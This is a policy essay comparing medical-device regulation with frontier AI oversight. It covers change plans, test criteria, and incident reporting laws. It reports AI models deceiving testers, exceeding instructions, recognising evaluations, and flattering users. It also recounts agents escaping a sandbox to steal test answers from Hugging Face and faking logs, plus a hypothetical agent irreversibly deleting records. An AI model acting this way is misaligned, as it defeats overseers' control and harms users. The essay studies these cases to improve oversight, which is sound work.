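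If the original developer has signed the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the Code covers its updates. Each signatory must write a Model Report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update it if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification has been "materially undermined". Grounds can include material changes through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computation a model uses while answering). If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

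| Rule | Whose changes it covers | What triggers new duties | Who applies the trigger first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | The developer's own | A "substantially modified version" | The developer, by a method it publishes |
| EU guidelines | Other companies' | More than one-third of the original training compute | The modifying company |
| Code of Practice | The signatory's own | Reasonable grounds to think the risk justification no longer holds | The signatory |

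Ordinary updates can avoid triggering any of these rules. Suppose a developer retrains its own chatbot to sound warmer, and the new version more often agrees with users who are wrong. The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. In California, the developer decides whether the change is substantial. Under the Code, it would probably conclude that flattery does not affect its case on weapons or cyberattacks, and leave its report unchanged. An outside company could also take a model that anyone can download and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original computation and so staying far below the one-third threshold.

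A developer's reading of the Code can widen the first gap. A signatory may skip the six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its tools and setting allow it to do. OpenAI says in its own framework that it will consider the update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". This wording omits propensities, such as flattery.

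These rules already contain some parts of a change plan. The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their risk justification would fail, and to describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that put a change plan in its framework would be legally bound to follow it. The rules still don't require developers to set pass marks before testing or to get an outsider's agreement to them.

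### An illustrative plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers. It has the same three parts as a device plan, and its numbers are illustrative. The developer would agree the plan with a public authority whose staff can judge the tests. The EU's AI Office is the closest candidate, though approving updates in advance would be a new task for it.

In the description of changes, the developer sorts its likely updates into three groups. The developer may release a "covered" change as soon as it passes the agreed tests, and keeps the results for inspection. For a "notify" change, the developer also sends the results to the authority ten working days before release, and the authority can ask for more tests. A change that needs "full reassessment" is outside the plan, so the developer reassesses the model's risks and agrees a new plan.

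| Change | Group | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Covered | Removes no safety instruction |
| Retrained safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests and replies | Covered | Does not loosen what the classifier blocks |
| Further training of the same base model | Notify | Uses only listed training signals, and at most 1% of the original computation across all updates |
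| Longer run time per answer | Notify | Stays within the budget used in the capability tests |
| New tool that only reads, such as web search | Notify | Cannot send messages or change files |
| New tool that acts, such as making payments | Full reassessment | |
| New base model | Full reassessment | |

The change plan covers a new system prompt because it leaves the model unchanged and the developer can reverse it within minutes. The prompt still needs testing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence, as graded by an AI model, by 24.7 percentage points but also cut correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model.

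The plan covers the classifier because the developer should be able to retrain it the same day users find a way around it. Loosening the classifier may be reasonable, for example if it blocks too many chemistry students, but the developer would have to notify the authority because the change removes a protection.

Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can affect any of the model's behaviour. The limits require the developer to keep the same base model and use only kinds of training that the authority has considered. The cap on computation applies to the total across all updates, so that a developer cannot avoid it by splitting one large change into many small ones.

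The list includes longer run time because, as Caputo points out, it can improve a model's answers without further training. If the original tests allowed the model $1,000 of computation per problem, the developer could raise users' limit from $1 to $100 per problem after notifying the authority. Nobody would have tested what the model can do with more than $1,000.

Adding even a search tool belongs in the notify group, because it can expose the model to web pages written to manipulate its output. A tool that lets the model take actions changes the kind of harm as well as the amount, because an error that previously produced only bad text can now transfer money out of a user's bank account.

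A new base model may have abilities that the old plan assumed it lacked. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. A plan written for a weaker model would have had the wrong safeguards and probably the wrong tests.

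The modification protocol sets the acceptance criteria. "Original" here means the version the authority assessed when it agreed the plan.

| What the developer tests | Criterion for release |
|---|---|
| Safe responses to a broad set of risky requests | Shown to be above 94%, where the original scored 95% |
| Severe failures, such as encouraging a suicidal user | None in 300,000 independent tests |
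| Flattery | Endorses false claims at most one point more often than the original |
| Deception and exceeding the task | No more frequent than in the original |
| Dangerous capabilities | Below the agreed thresholds at the longest run time on offer |
| Concerns raised by expert testers | Somebody outside the product team has investigated each one and answered it in writing |

The protocol also has to protect the tests. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions. An outside body could therefore hold the cases, tell the developer only whether it passed, and limit the number of attempts. The developer would also need an AI grader, since nobody can read 300,000 replies by hand. In one audit of medical note-taking software, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the grader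 confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The plan should therefore lock the grader's version and instructions so that a developer can't pass by changing the grader.

After the update passed, the developer would release it to 1% of users first. The plan would state which results require the developer to restore the old version.

The impact assessment matters most for changes that interact. Suppose the developer adds web search to a chatbot, lets it run for longer and makes its tone friendlier. Each change might pass its own tests, but together they could lead the chatbot to spend ten minutes collecting web pages that support a user's delusion. The developer would also give companies that build on its model time to retest their products.

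### How many tests would be enough?

If a failure has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, which is about 3/n for small rates. To show with 95% confidence that a severe failure happens less than once in 100,000 cases, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 tests with no failures.

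OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in 100,000 encountered the failure each week, that would be 12,000 people a week. The true number could be far lower, since 3/n is an upper limit, but the tests could not rule out 12,000. Lowering the limit to one person a week would take 3.6 billion tests without a failure. At ten cents a test, the developer would pay $30,000 to establish the first limit and $360 million to establish the second.

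This calculation favours the developer. It treats one test as one user's week, although many people have dozens of conversations in a week. It also assumes the tests are independent, which 300,000 rewordings of the same 3,000 questions are not. If the grader caught only half of all failures, the limit would double to 24,000 people a week. Testing before release can therefore catch common and moderately rare failures, but the developer has to look for the rarest ones after release.

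The first criterion uses a fixed floor for the same reason the stroke software's plan does. If each update could instead score one percentage point below its predecessor, ten updates could take a model from 95% safe responses to 85%, tripling the share of unsafe ones. The test is feasible with about 3,300 independent requests. That number, calculated by the method used for the stroke software, would give the test an 80% chance of showing that a model still at 95% is above 94%.

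A fixed baseline can become too easy to meet. If an update raises the safe-response rate to 98%, a later update could lower it by nearly four points and still pass. The authority should be able to raise the floor after an improvement, and the developer should not be able to lower it. The plan should also set separate floors for subjects such as self-harm, because the average can be good even when the result for one subject is bad.

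### Would the plan have stopped the GPT-4o update?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, or "sycophantic". ChatGPT began to praise poor ideas and encourage users' anger or doubts. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

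OpenAI explained the failure in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these results against its expert testers' vague unease, and it released the update on the basis of the results.

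Under the illustrative plan, OpenAI would have had three reasons to stop. First, the ratings were a new training signal, so the update would not have qualified as further training listed in the plan and would have needed full reassessment. Second, the update would very likely have failed the flattery criterion. Third, someone would have had to investigate the testers' unease before release.

The flattery criterion benefits from hindsight, although OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, so a careful drafter might have included it in 2025. The criterion on expert concerns is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the problem. Testers will sometimes be wrong, and each false alarm might delay an update by a few days, but that is a minor drawback for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

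The user trial should not have counted as evidence of safety. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model may do better in such a trial than an honest one. OpenAI later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics were good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the company's own bar

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

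Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and people expected the new version to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The improvement and the failure may be connected, since a model that works for longer without help has more chances to exceed its instructions. A developer should address such links in its impact assessment.

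The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that tests of a model's behaviour, as well as its abilities, can stop a release at a leading company, and that a developer will sometimes fail its own product. But the public does not know what score the model needed, what it got, or whether OpenAI set the threshold before seeing the result. If the next version passes, outsiders could not tell whether the model was better or the test was easier. Under a change plan, the authority would have the threshold on file, and the developer would have to meet it with any revised model or openly request a new one.

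### Can a plan cover a product with no intended use?

Every change under a device plan must stay within the device's intended use, and a general-purpose model has none. The illustrative plan instead sets limits on the change itself, covering the base model, the training signals, the computation, the tools and the run time. An inspector can check all of these from records, but they are weaker limits than an intended use because two training runs of the same size can have very different effects.

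Nobody can write a criterion for an ability they haven't thought of. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use. A change plan can partly allow for this by requiring open-ended testing with each notified update, and by requiring that the plan be suspended when anyone discovers a dangerous new ability. The developer could then release only emergency fixes until it had reassessed the model. These measures don't help with abilities that stay undiscovered, which is a good reason to exclude further training from the changes the plan covers.

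### Models that recognise tests

Acceptance criteria depend on a model behaving in tests roughly as it will with users, and that is becoming less safe to assume. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

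Suppose, as a worst case, that a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of the 300,000 tests for severe failures, and that it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12,000 tests would then show how it treats ordinary users. If none of those found a failure, the developer could put the failure rate no higher than one in 4,000, or 300,000 people a week, instead of one in 100,000. The true rate is probably lower, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently. But the developer would need evidence of that before relying on all 300,000 tests.

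Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, with users' permission and with their names removed. They can also compare how a model behaves when its reasoning mentions a possible test with how it behaves when it doesn't. The plan should require developers to report how often each new version recognises tests, because a version that does so more often may score higher without being safer. That figure should not become a pass mark, because a developer could meet it by training the model to stop mentioning possible tests, which would make it harder to tell when the model recognises one.

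### Who writes the criteria?

Device manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria too, but the FDA has to agree to them. Frontier developers have more freedom. Under California's law, a large developer may make a material change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower a threshold, release a model under the new threshold and publish its justification afterwards.

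Outsiders could write better criteria if asked. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a complete draft for a hypothetical developer, with a section on updating model reports, so a common template for change plans seems achievable. Outsiders are also starting to get the access they would need. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The pilot has protocols for on-site work, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors in that position could review a plan's criteria before testing began. OpenAI runs the pilot, however, so their review would strengthen a public authority's review but could not replace it.

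### Updates that outpace the reviewer

A developer might revise a system prompt several times in a week, and no authority could review every revision. Under a change plan, the authority reviews the tests once and the developer applies them to many updates. Even the ten-day notice should be tolerable for further training, which takes time anyway. In an emergency, the developer could release a fix first and test it fully afterwards, provided it told the authority the same day.

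New base models are the harder problem. A device may stay on sale for years, so a manufacturer can spend months on a plan and still benefit from it. But OpenAI intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of GPT-6 Astra. If the authority needed six months to agree a plan, a model could be obsolete before its plan took effect. The developer and the authority could save time by agreeing the test methods, the grader and the notice periods once for all the developer's models. Each new base model would then need only its own risk assessment, limits and baseline, which might take just weeks if the authority had enough experts.

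### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Its owner revises it when the evidence changes. The usual models come from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse.

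Suppose a developer claims that novices can't use its model to make a known pathogen, because its classifier blocks 99% of such requests and the answers that get through are too incomplete to follow. A researcher then publishes a simple way around the classifier. A change plan would not require the developer to do anything, because the developer has changed nothing. Under a safety case, the developer would have to repair its argument or restrict the model, since one of its two reasons no longer holds.

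When the developer instead makes its chatbot friendlier, the safety case about pathogens is unaffected, but the change plan requires the developer to run the flattery test.

| | Change plan | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts new work | An update the developer wants to make | Any evidence that weakens a step in the argument |
| Main strength | The developer cannot move the pass mark after seeing a result | It can take account of surprises |
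| Main weakness | It misses harms that nobody listed | The developer can rewrite the argument to suit a result |

The Model Report under the EU Code already resembles a safety case. It contains a justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and a changelog with numbered versions. A signatory could add a change plan whose criteria would support particular steps in the justification. If new evidence invalidated one of those steps, the signatory would lose permission to release the changes covered by the plan.

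A safety case can also apply earlier than a plan tied to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when the company's own staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. A model that deceives its testers could do damage in either of the first two stages. A developer that keeps a safety case from training onwards has to explain why its safeguards are adequate at each stage. It should also keep every earlier version of the case, so that an auditor can see whether the argument changed because the evidence did or because the model had failed a test.

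## How are failures found after release, in devices and in frontier models?

Tests before release miss rare faults and can't show how a product will perform once its surroundings change. Device regulators therefore require post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analysing evidence on how a product performs in use. The FDA's idea of accepting less evidence about generative AI devices before release would make this surveillance more important. So far, surveillance has worked badly for AI devices, and the laws under which frontier developers report incidents share some of its weaknesses.

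### From a complaint to a recall

Consider again the invented stroke software that discarded half of a scan and sent no alert. The regulator has to learn of the fault, even if the manufacturer can fix it. In the US that takes several steps:

1. The hospital complains to the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer decides whether it has to report the event. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain that it must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. User error can count too.
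3. The manufacturer reports to the FDA within 30 days, or within five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.
4. It adds standard codes for the fault, the part involved and the harm.
5. The manufacturer and the FDA look for similar reports. One missed alert may be bad luck, but six from hospitals with the same scanner suggest a fault in the software.
6. The manufacturer corrects the devices where they are or takes them back. The FDA calls both a recall, so a software update can be a recall.

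The FDA grades each recall by hazard. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* summarises the three classes: class I if the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death, class II if the harm would be temporary or serious harm is unlikely, and class III if the product is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). This kind of reporting is passive, meaning the regulator waits for others to notice and report problems. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while individual doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. In practice almost all reports come from industry, so the company that made a device usually decides whether it failed. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts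 the share of MAUDE reports from healthcare facilities at about 0.5% and from voluntary reporters at about 0.7%.

Regulators can also require manufacturers to look for problems. Under section 522 of the US device law, the FDA may order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale, as Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) explains. The EU routinely requires active surveillance. Every manufacturer needs a surveillance plan, and makers of devices in class IIa and above must write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, even if no single incident would be reportable. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious threat to public health.

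### Common codes for what went wrong

Regulators use the IMDRF's adverse event codes to recognise the same fault in reports from different countries. In a coding guide published in February, the IMDRF (2026) works through an invented case in which AI software fails to flag pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The patient, a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, ends up in intensive care. The fault appears only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

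| Group of codes | Codes for the chest X-ray case |
|---|---|
| Device problem | False negative result |
| Component | Computer software |
| Signs and conditions | Pneumonia |
| Health impact | Delay to diagnosis, disease progression and three others |
| Type of investigation | Review of event logs; analysis of information from the user |
| Findings | Problem in AI training or validation |
| Conclusion | Cause traced to AI training or validation |

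The codes form a hierarchy. "False negative result" belongs under a broader term for incorrect or imprecise results, so a regulator who searches for the broader term also finds every false negative and false positive. Other codes indicate missing information, so a manufacturer that knows only which device was involved can submit a fully coded report at once and update it as the investigation proceeds.

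The IMDRF revises the codes every year. It received 380 change requests for the March 2026 edition and accepted 128, according to its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). It also linked the upper levels of the device-problem codes to MedDRA, the terminology that drug regulators use.

Sharing the coded reports is still slow. Under the exchange rules of the IMDRF (2024), one regulator sends another a request listing devices, dates and codes, and the other replies with a spreadsheet by secure email. They must already have a confidentiality agreement and may not share anything that identifies a patient. Drug regulators, by contrast, have a global database maintained by the WHO. The device spreadsheet does have a column for the software version, which regulators would need to see that the X-ray failures began with version 2.3. But it leaves out reports from hospitals and patients.

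### What recalls show about AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter of August 2025, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the list. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. Many AI devices are machines with some AI inside, and another 27 events involved physical or biochemical hazards.

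Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may be an artefact. Many AI devices are recent, so their later recalls haven't happened yet, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge the short follow-up. But the early clustering seems real. Using a method that allows for differing follow-up, they estimated that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the first recalls in five years still came in the first year.

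Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Large companies also sell to more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, so their products may not be worse. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, though manufacturers could be fixing many AI faults this way.

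### Why MAUDE misses so much

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A blood glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes accounted for 594 of the reports. In the paper's table, the four most-reported product types make up 82% of reports, which doesn't fit its statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. On either figure, most AI devices had few reports or none.

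The reports also lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The database recorded two deaths, but neither report suggested that the device was to blame. In another case, a patient had chest pain after heart-scan software gave a negative result. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst.

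Triage software, which includes Viz.ai's and Aidoc's stroke products, had two reports in all. Aidoc's product missed nearly a fifth of the blockages in its own test, so misses in hospitals can't be as rare as two reports would suggest. Hardian Health later counted 83 triage products and found no reports for any of them. Its search evidently missed the two that Babic and colleagues had found, but the difference between none and two hardly matters for products used on so many patients.

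One explanation is that a wrong prediction may not count as a malfunction. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The software may be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but nobody looking at one patient at a time could tell. MAUDE collects reports of single events, so it misses this kind of error.

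Drift goes unreported for the same reason. A hospital may start treating older patients than those in the training data, for example, or the relationship between symptoms and disease may change. Either can make the software gradually less accurate without any event that a manufacturer has to report. Bias is also hard to detect from individual reports. If a skin cancer program wrongly flags harmless moles more often on pale patients, each report would look like an ordinary false alarm. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to submit quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use, with checks on how the software performs for different groups. That would be a large step towards the EU's periodic reports.

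Doctors also underreport device problems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys, so these averages are rough. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* asked physicians why they might not report to the FDA. The most common reasons were not knowing how and not having time, each given by 68%, and 55% did not know that they should. AI makes underreporting worse, because a doctor who overrules a bad suggestion has no injured patient to report and may start ignoring the software.

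Even complete reports of failures would not show how often people used the device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* notes that MAUDE does not record how many procedures doctors perform, so its reports cannot give rates of adverse events. Suppose product A has 20 reports from two million scans and product B has five from 50,000. Product B fails ten times as often per scan, but MAUDE would show only that A has four times as many reports. Product A's maker might also be more honest about its failures. Hardian Health found that the maker of one radiotherapy planning program had reported small issues over 90 times, all resolved without a recall. If a regulator ranked companies by their number of reports, it would discourage them from looking for problems.

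### What must frontier developers report?

The laws on frontier models require reports of serious incidents, but they define them in quite different ways.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The Act: "without undue delay". The Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
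| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The same harms, without the Code's addition | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest or most widespread cases | The national market surveillance authority | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency | Anonymised annual summaries |
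| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same events as in California | 72 hours in New York | State agencies, in New York an office of the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the New York office |

Some of these duties do not apply yet. New York's begin in January 2027, and Article 73 can have little effect before the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already covers injuries. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55, but the Commission has since published a separate template for reports on general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

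The state laws require very little detail in incident reports. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Large developers must separately send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

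### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested these laws. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing.

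OpenAI then disclosed the incident voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether any state law required a report. Because nobody was hurt, only the clause on deception could apply. It requires that the models deceived their developer in a way the evaluation was not designed to elicit, and that this deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A company might need a full investigation to establish this, although a report is meant to prompt that investigation. At a hearing in August, a California emergency official said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

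The EU's Code covers the breach better because its list includes serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not they injure anyone, but the underlying duty in the Act is still vague. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report another incident, which involved RubyGems in May 2026, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

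The public therefore knows little about how much developers have reported. California must begin publishing its anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders keep their own records, such as *Incident 1604* in the public AI Incident Database, on the Hugging Face breach, but these records depend largely on what the companies and their victims disclose.

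OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, the state government recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

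### An agent deletes a customer's records

Suppose a developer updates a frontier model that a software company uses in an agent for tidying business records. The next day, a furniture wholesaler tells the agent to merge duplicate entries, and the agent deletes 40,000 customer records and their backup. Until the update, the agent had always asked for permission before deleting anything.

Suppose instead that the customer is a hospital, the records list patients' allergies, and a patient dies after receiving a drug she was allergic to.

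| Rule | The wholesaler loses its records | A hospital patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and the Code | Perhaps: the developer has 15 days if lost data counts as serious harm to property | The developer tells the AI Office within 10 days |
| EU Article 73 | No duty, because the agent is not high-risk | A duty only if the agent is a high-risk system and the rules already apply |
| California | No duty | The developer has 15 days if the failure counts as loss of control |
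| New York and Illinois | No duty | The same test, with 72 hours in New York from 2027 |
| EU data protection law | The wholesaler tells its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The hospital does the same |
| US device law | No duty | No duty if the agent is only administrative software. If it is a device, its maker has 30 days |

In the wholesaler's case, no one has a clear duty to report the incident to an AI regulator. The one firm reporting duty falls on the customer, under a privacy law, and applies only if the customer is subject to EU rules. That report would go to the data protection authority, which may never learn which model the agent used.

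Even the death might go unreported in the US. The agent had permission to edit the records and made a terrible decision, which a lawyer could argue is an error rather than a "loss of control". The model's developer may also not know about the death. The hospital would complain to the software company, which has no duty under these frontier AI laws to pass the complaint on. In both California and the EU, the developer's reporting deadline starts to run only when it learns of the incident, so it has little reason to make complaints easy to send.

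### What AI regulators could borrow

Common codes would be fairly easy to copy. AI incident reports could use one code for what the model did ("irreversible action without confirmation"), one for the harm ("loss of data") and one for the cause, with "not yet known" as an acceptable answer. They should also give the exact model version. If a wholesaler, a dentist and a school each reported deletions by agents from different companies, the shared version number would lead regulators to suspect a recent update to the underlying model. The European Commission already aims to align its reports with a common framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and AI regulators could build on that.

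The most useful device rule is probably the US duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to do serious harm if it happened again. Under a similar rule, the wholesaler's case could be reportable, because the same fault could delete a hospital's allergy records. Reporting near-misses could also have helped in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An outside authority might not have acted sooner, but a duty to report would at least have made someone at the company decide what those signs meant.

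A near-miss rule could flood a small agency with trivial reports. Deadlines that depend on severity would help, because a developer could report a death or a break-in within days and lesser failures in a periodic summary. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company that looks hard for faults doesn't suffer for finding them. They would give agencies the power to investigate, since agencies can rarely answer the important questions from a first report.

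Periodic reports would suit AI even better than they suit devices. Each quarter, a developer could state how many times its agents ran, how often they took an irreversible step without asking, and how these figures changed with each version. The report would include the total number of uses, which MAUDE lacks and which is needed to calculate a failure rate. It could also reveal a gradual increase in flattery or wrong medical advice that no single complaint would show.

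Regulators also need a way to act on what they learn. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. California has proposed a shutdown power, but a power to order a rollback to the previous version would often be better, because it would stop a fault introduced by an update while leaving customers with a working product. The regulator would have to check what the update had fixed, because a rollback might reopen a way to get weapons advice from the model.

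### Why AI failures are harder to trace

Failures of a frontier model are spread across many products. Suppose an update makes agents delete the wrong file once in every 100,000 runs, and 200 companies each run the model 5,000 times a week. There would be ten wrong deletions a week in total, but each company would see only one about every 20 weeks and might well blame its own software. A device manufacturer at least receives the complaints about its own product, whereas a model's developer needs other companies to forward the complaints they receive.

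Privacy also makes failures harder to find. A developer could find more by reading more conversations, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and some businesses pay for a service that keeps no record of what they send. Device regulators remove patients' identities before exchanging reports, which is much harder to do with a long conversation full of personal details. Developers can have software search conversations for signs of failure and give human reviewers only the counts, but the software will miss failures its designers did not anticipate.

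Deliberate misuse produces few complaints. If a nurse sets a pump wrongly, the hospital usually has a reason to find out what happened. But a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing emails has no reason to complain, and the victims don't know which model wrote the emails. Regulators will have to learn about such cases from the police, banks and the developers' own monitoring, and they should not treat a low number of reports as evidence that misuse is rare.

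### Recalls and rollbacks

A developer can correct a fault in a model it runs on its own servers much faster than a manufacturer can correct one in a medical device, but it can do much less about a fault in an open-weight model.

| | Medical device | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the affected copies | Sales records and device identifiers | Every copy is under the developer's control | Nobody has a full list |
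| Removing the fault | Contact each customer, then repair, update or take back the device | Return all users to an earlier version | Publish a warning and a better version |
| Time needed | Often months or years | Hours or days | Some copies will never change |

Lee and colleagues found that 108 of their 182 recall events (59.3%) were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o. Websites that host an open-weight model can take down a dangerous version, but not the copies people already have. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on tests before release to protect against faults in open-weight models.

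Central logs are the other advantage, because the developer of a hosted model can count every run and compare versions within hours, while a device manufacturer may never learn how often a hospital uses its software. But OpenAI had its own records in July, and Hugging Face still stopped the attack first. According to Mission Local, the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Developers should therefore keep logs where their models can't alter them, and make someone outside the product team responsible for following up anything odd.

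A rollback also can't undo what a model has already done. If the developer in the invented case restored the old version on Wednesday, no more agents would delete records because of the update, but the wholesaler's records would still be gone. But the developer could use its logs to find every customer whose agent had deleted files since Monday, and tell those customers to check their backups before overwriting them.

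## Could countries coordinate frontier AI oversight as they did device regulation?

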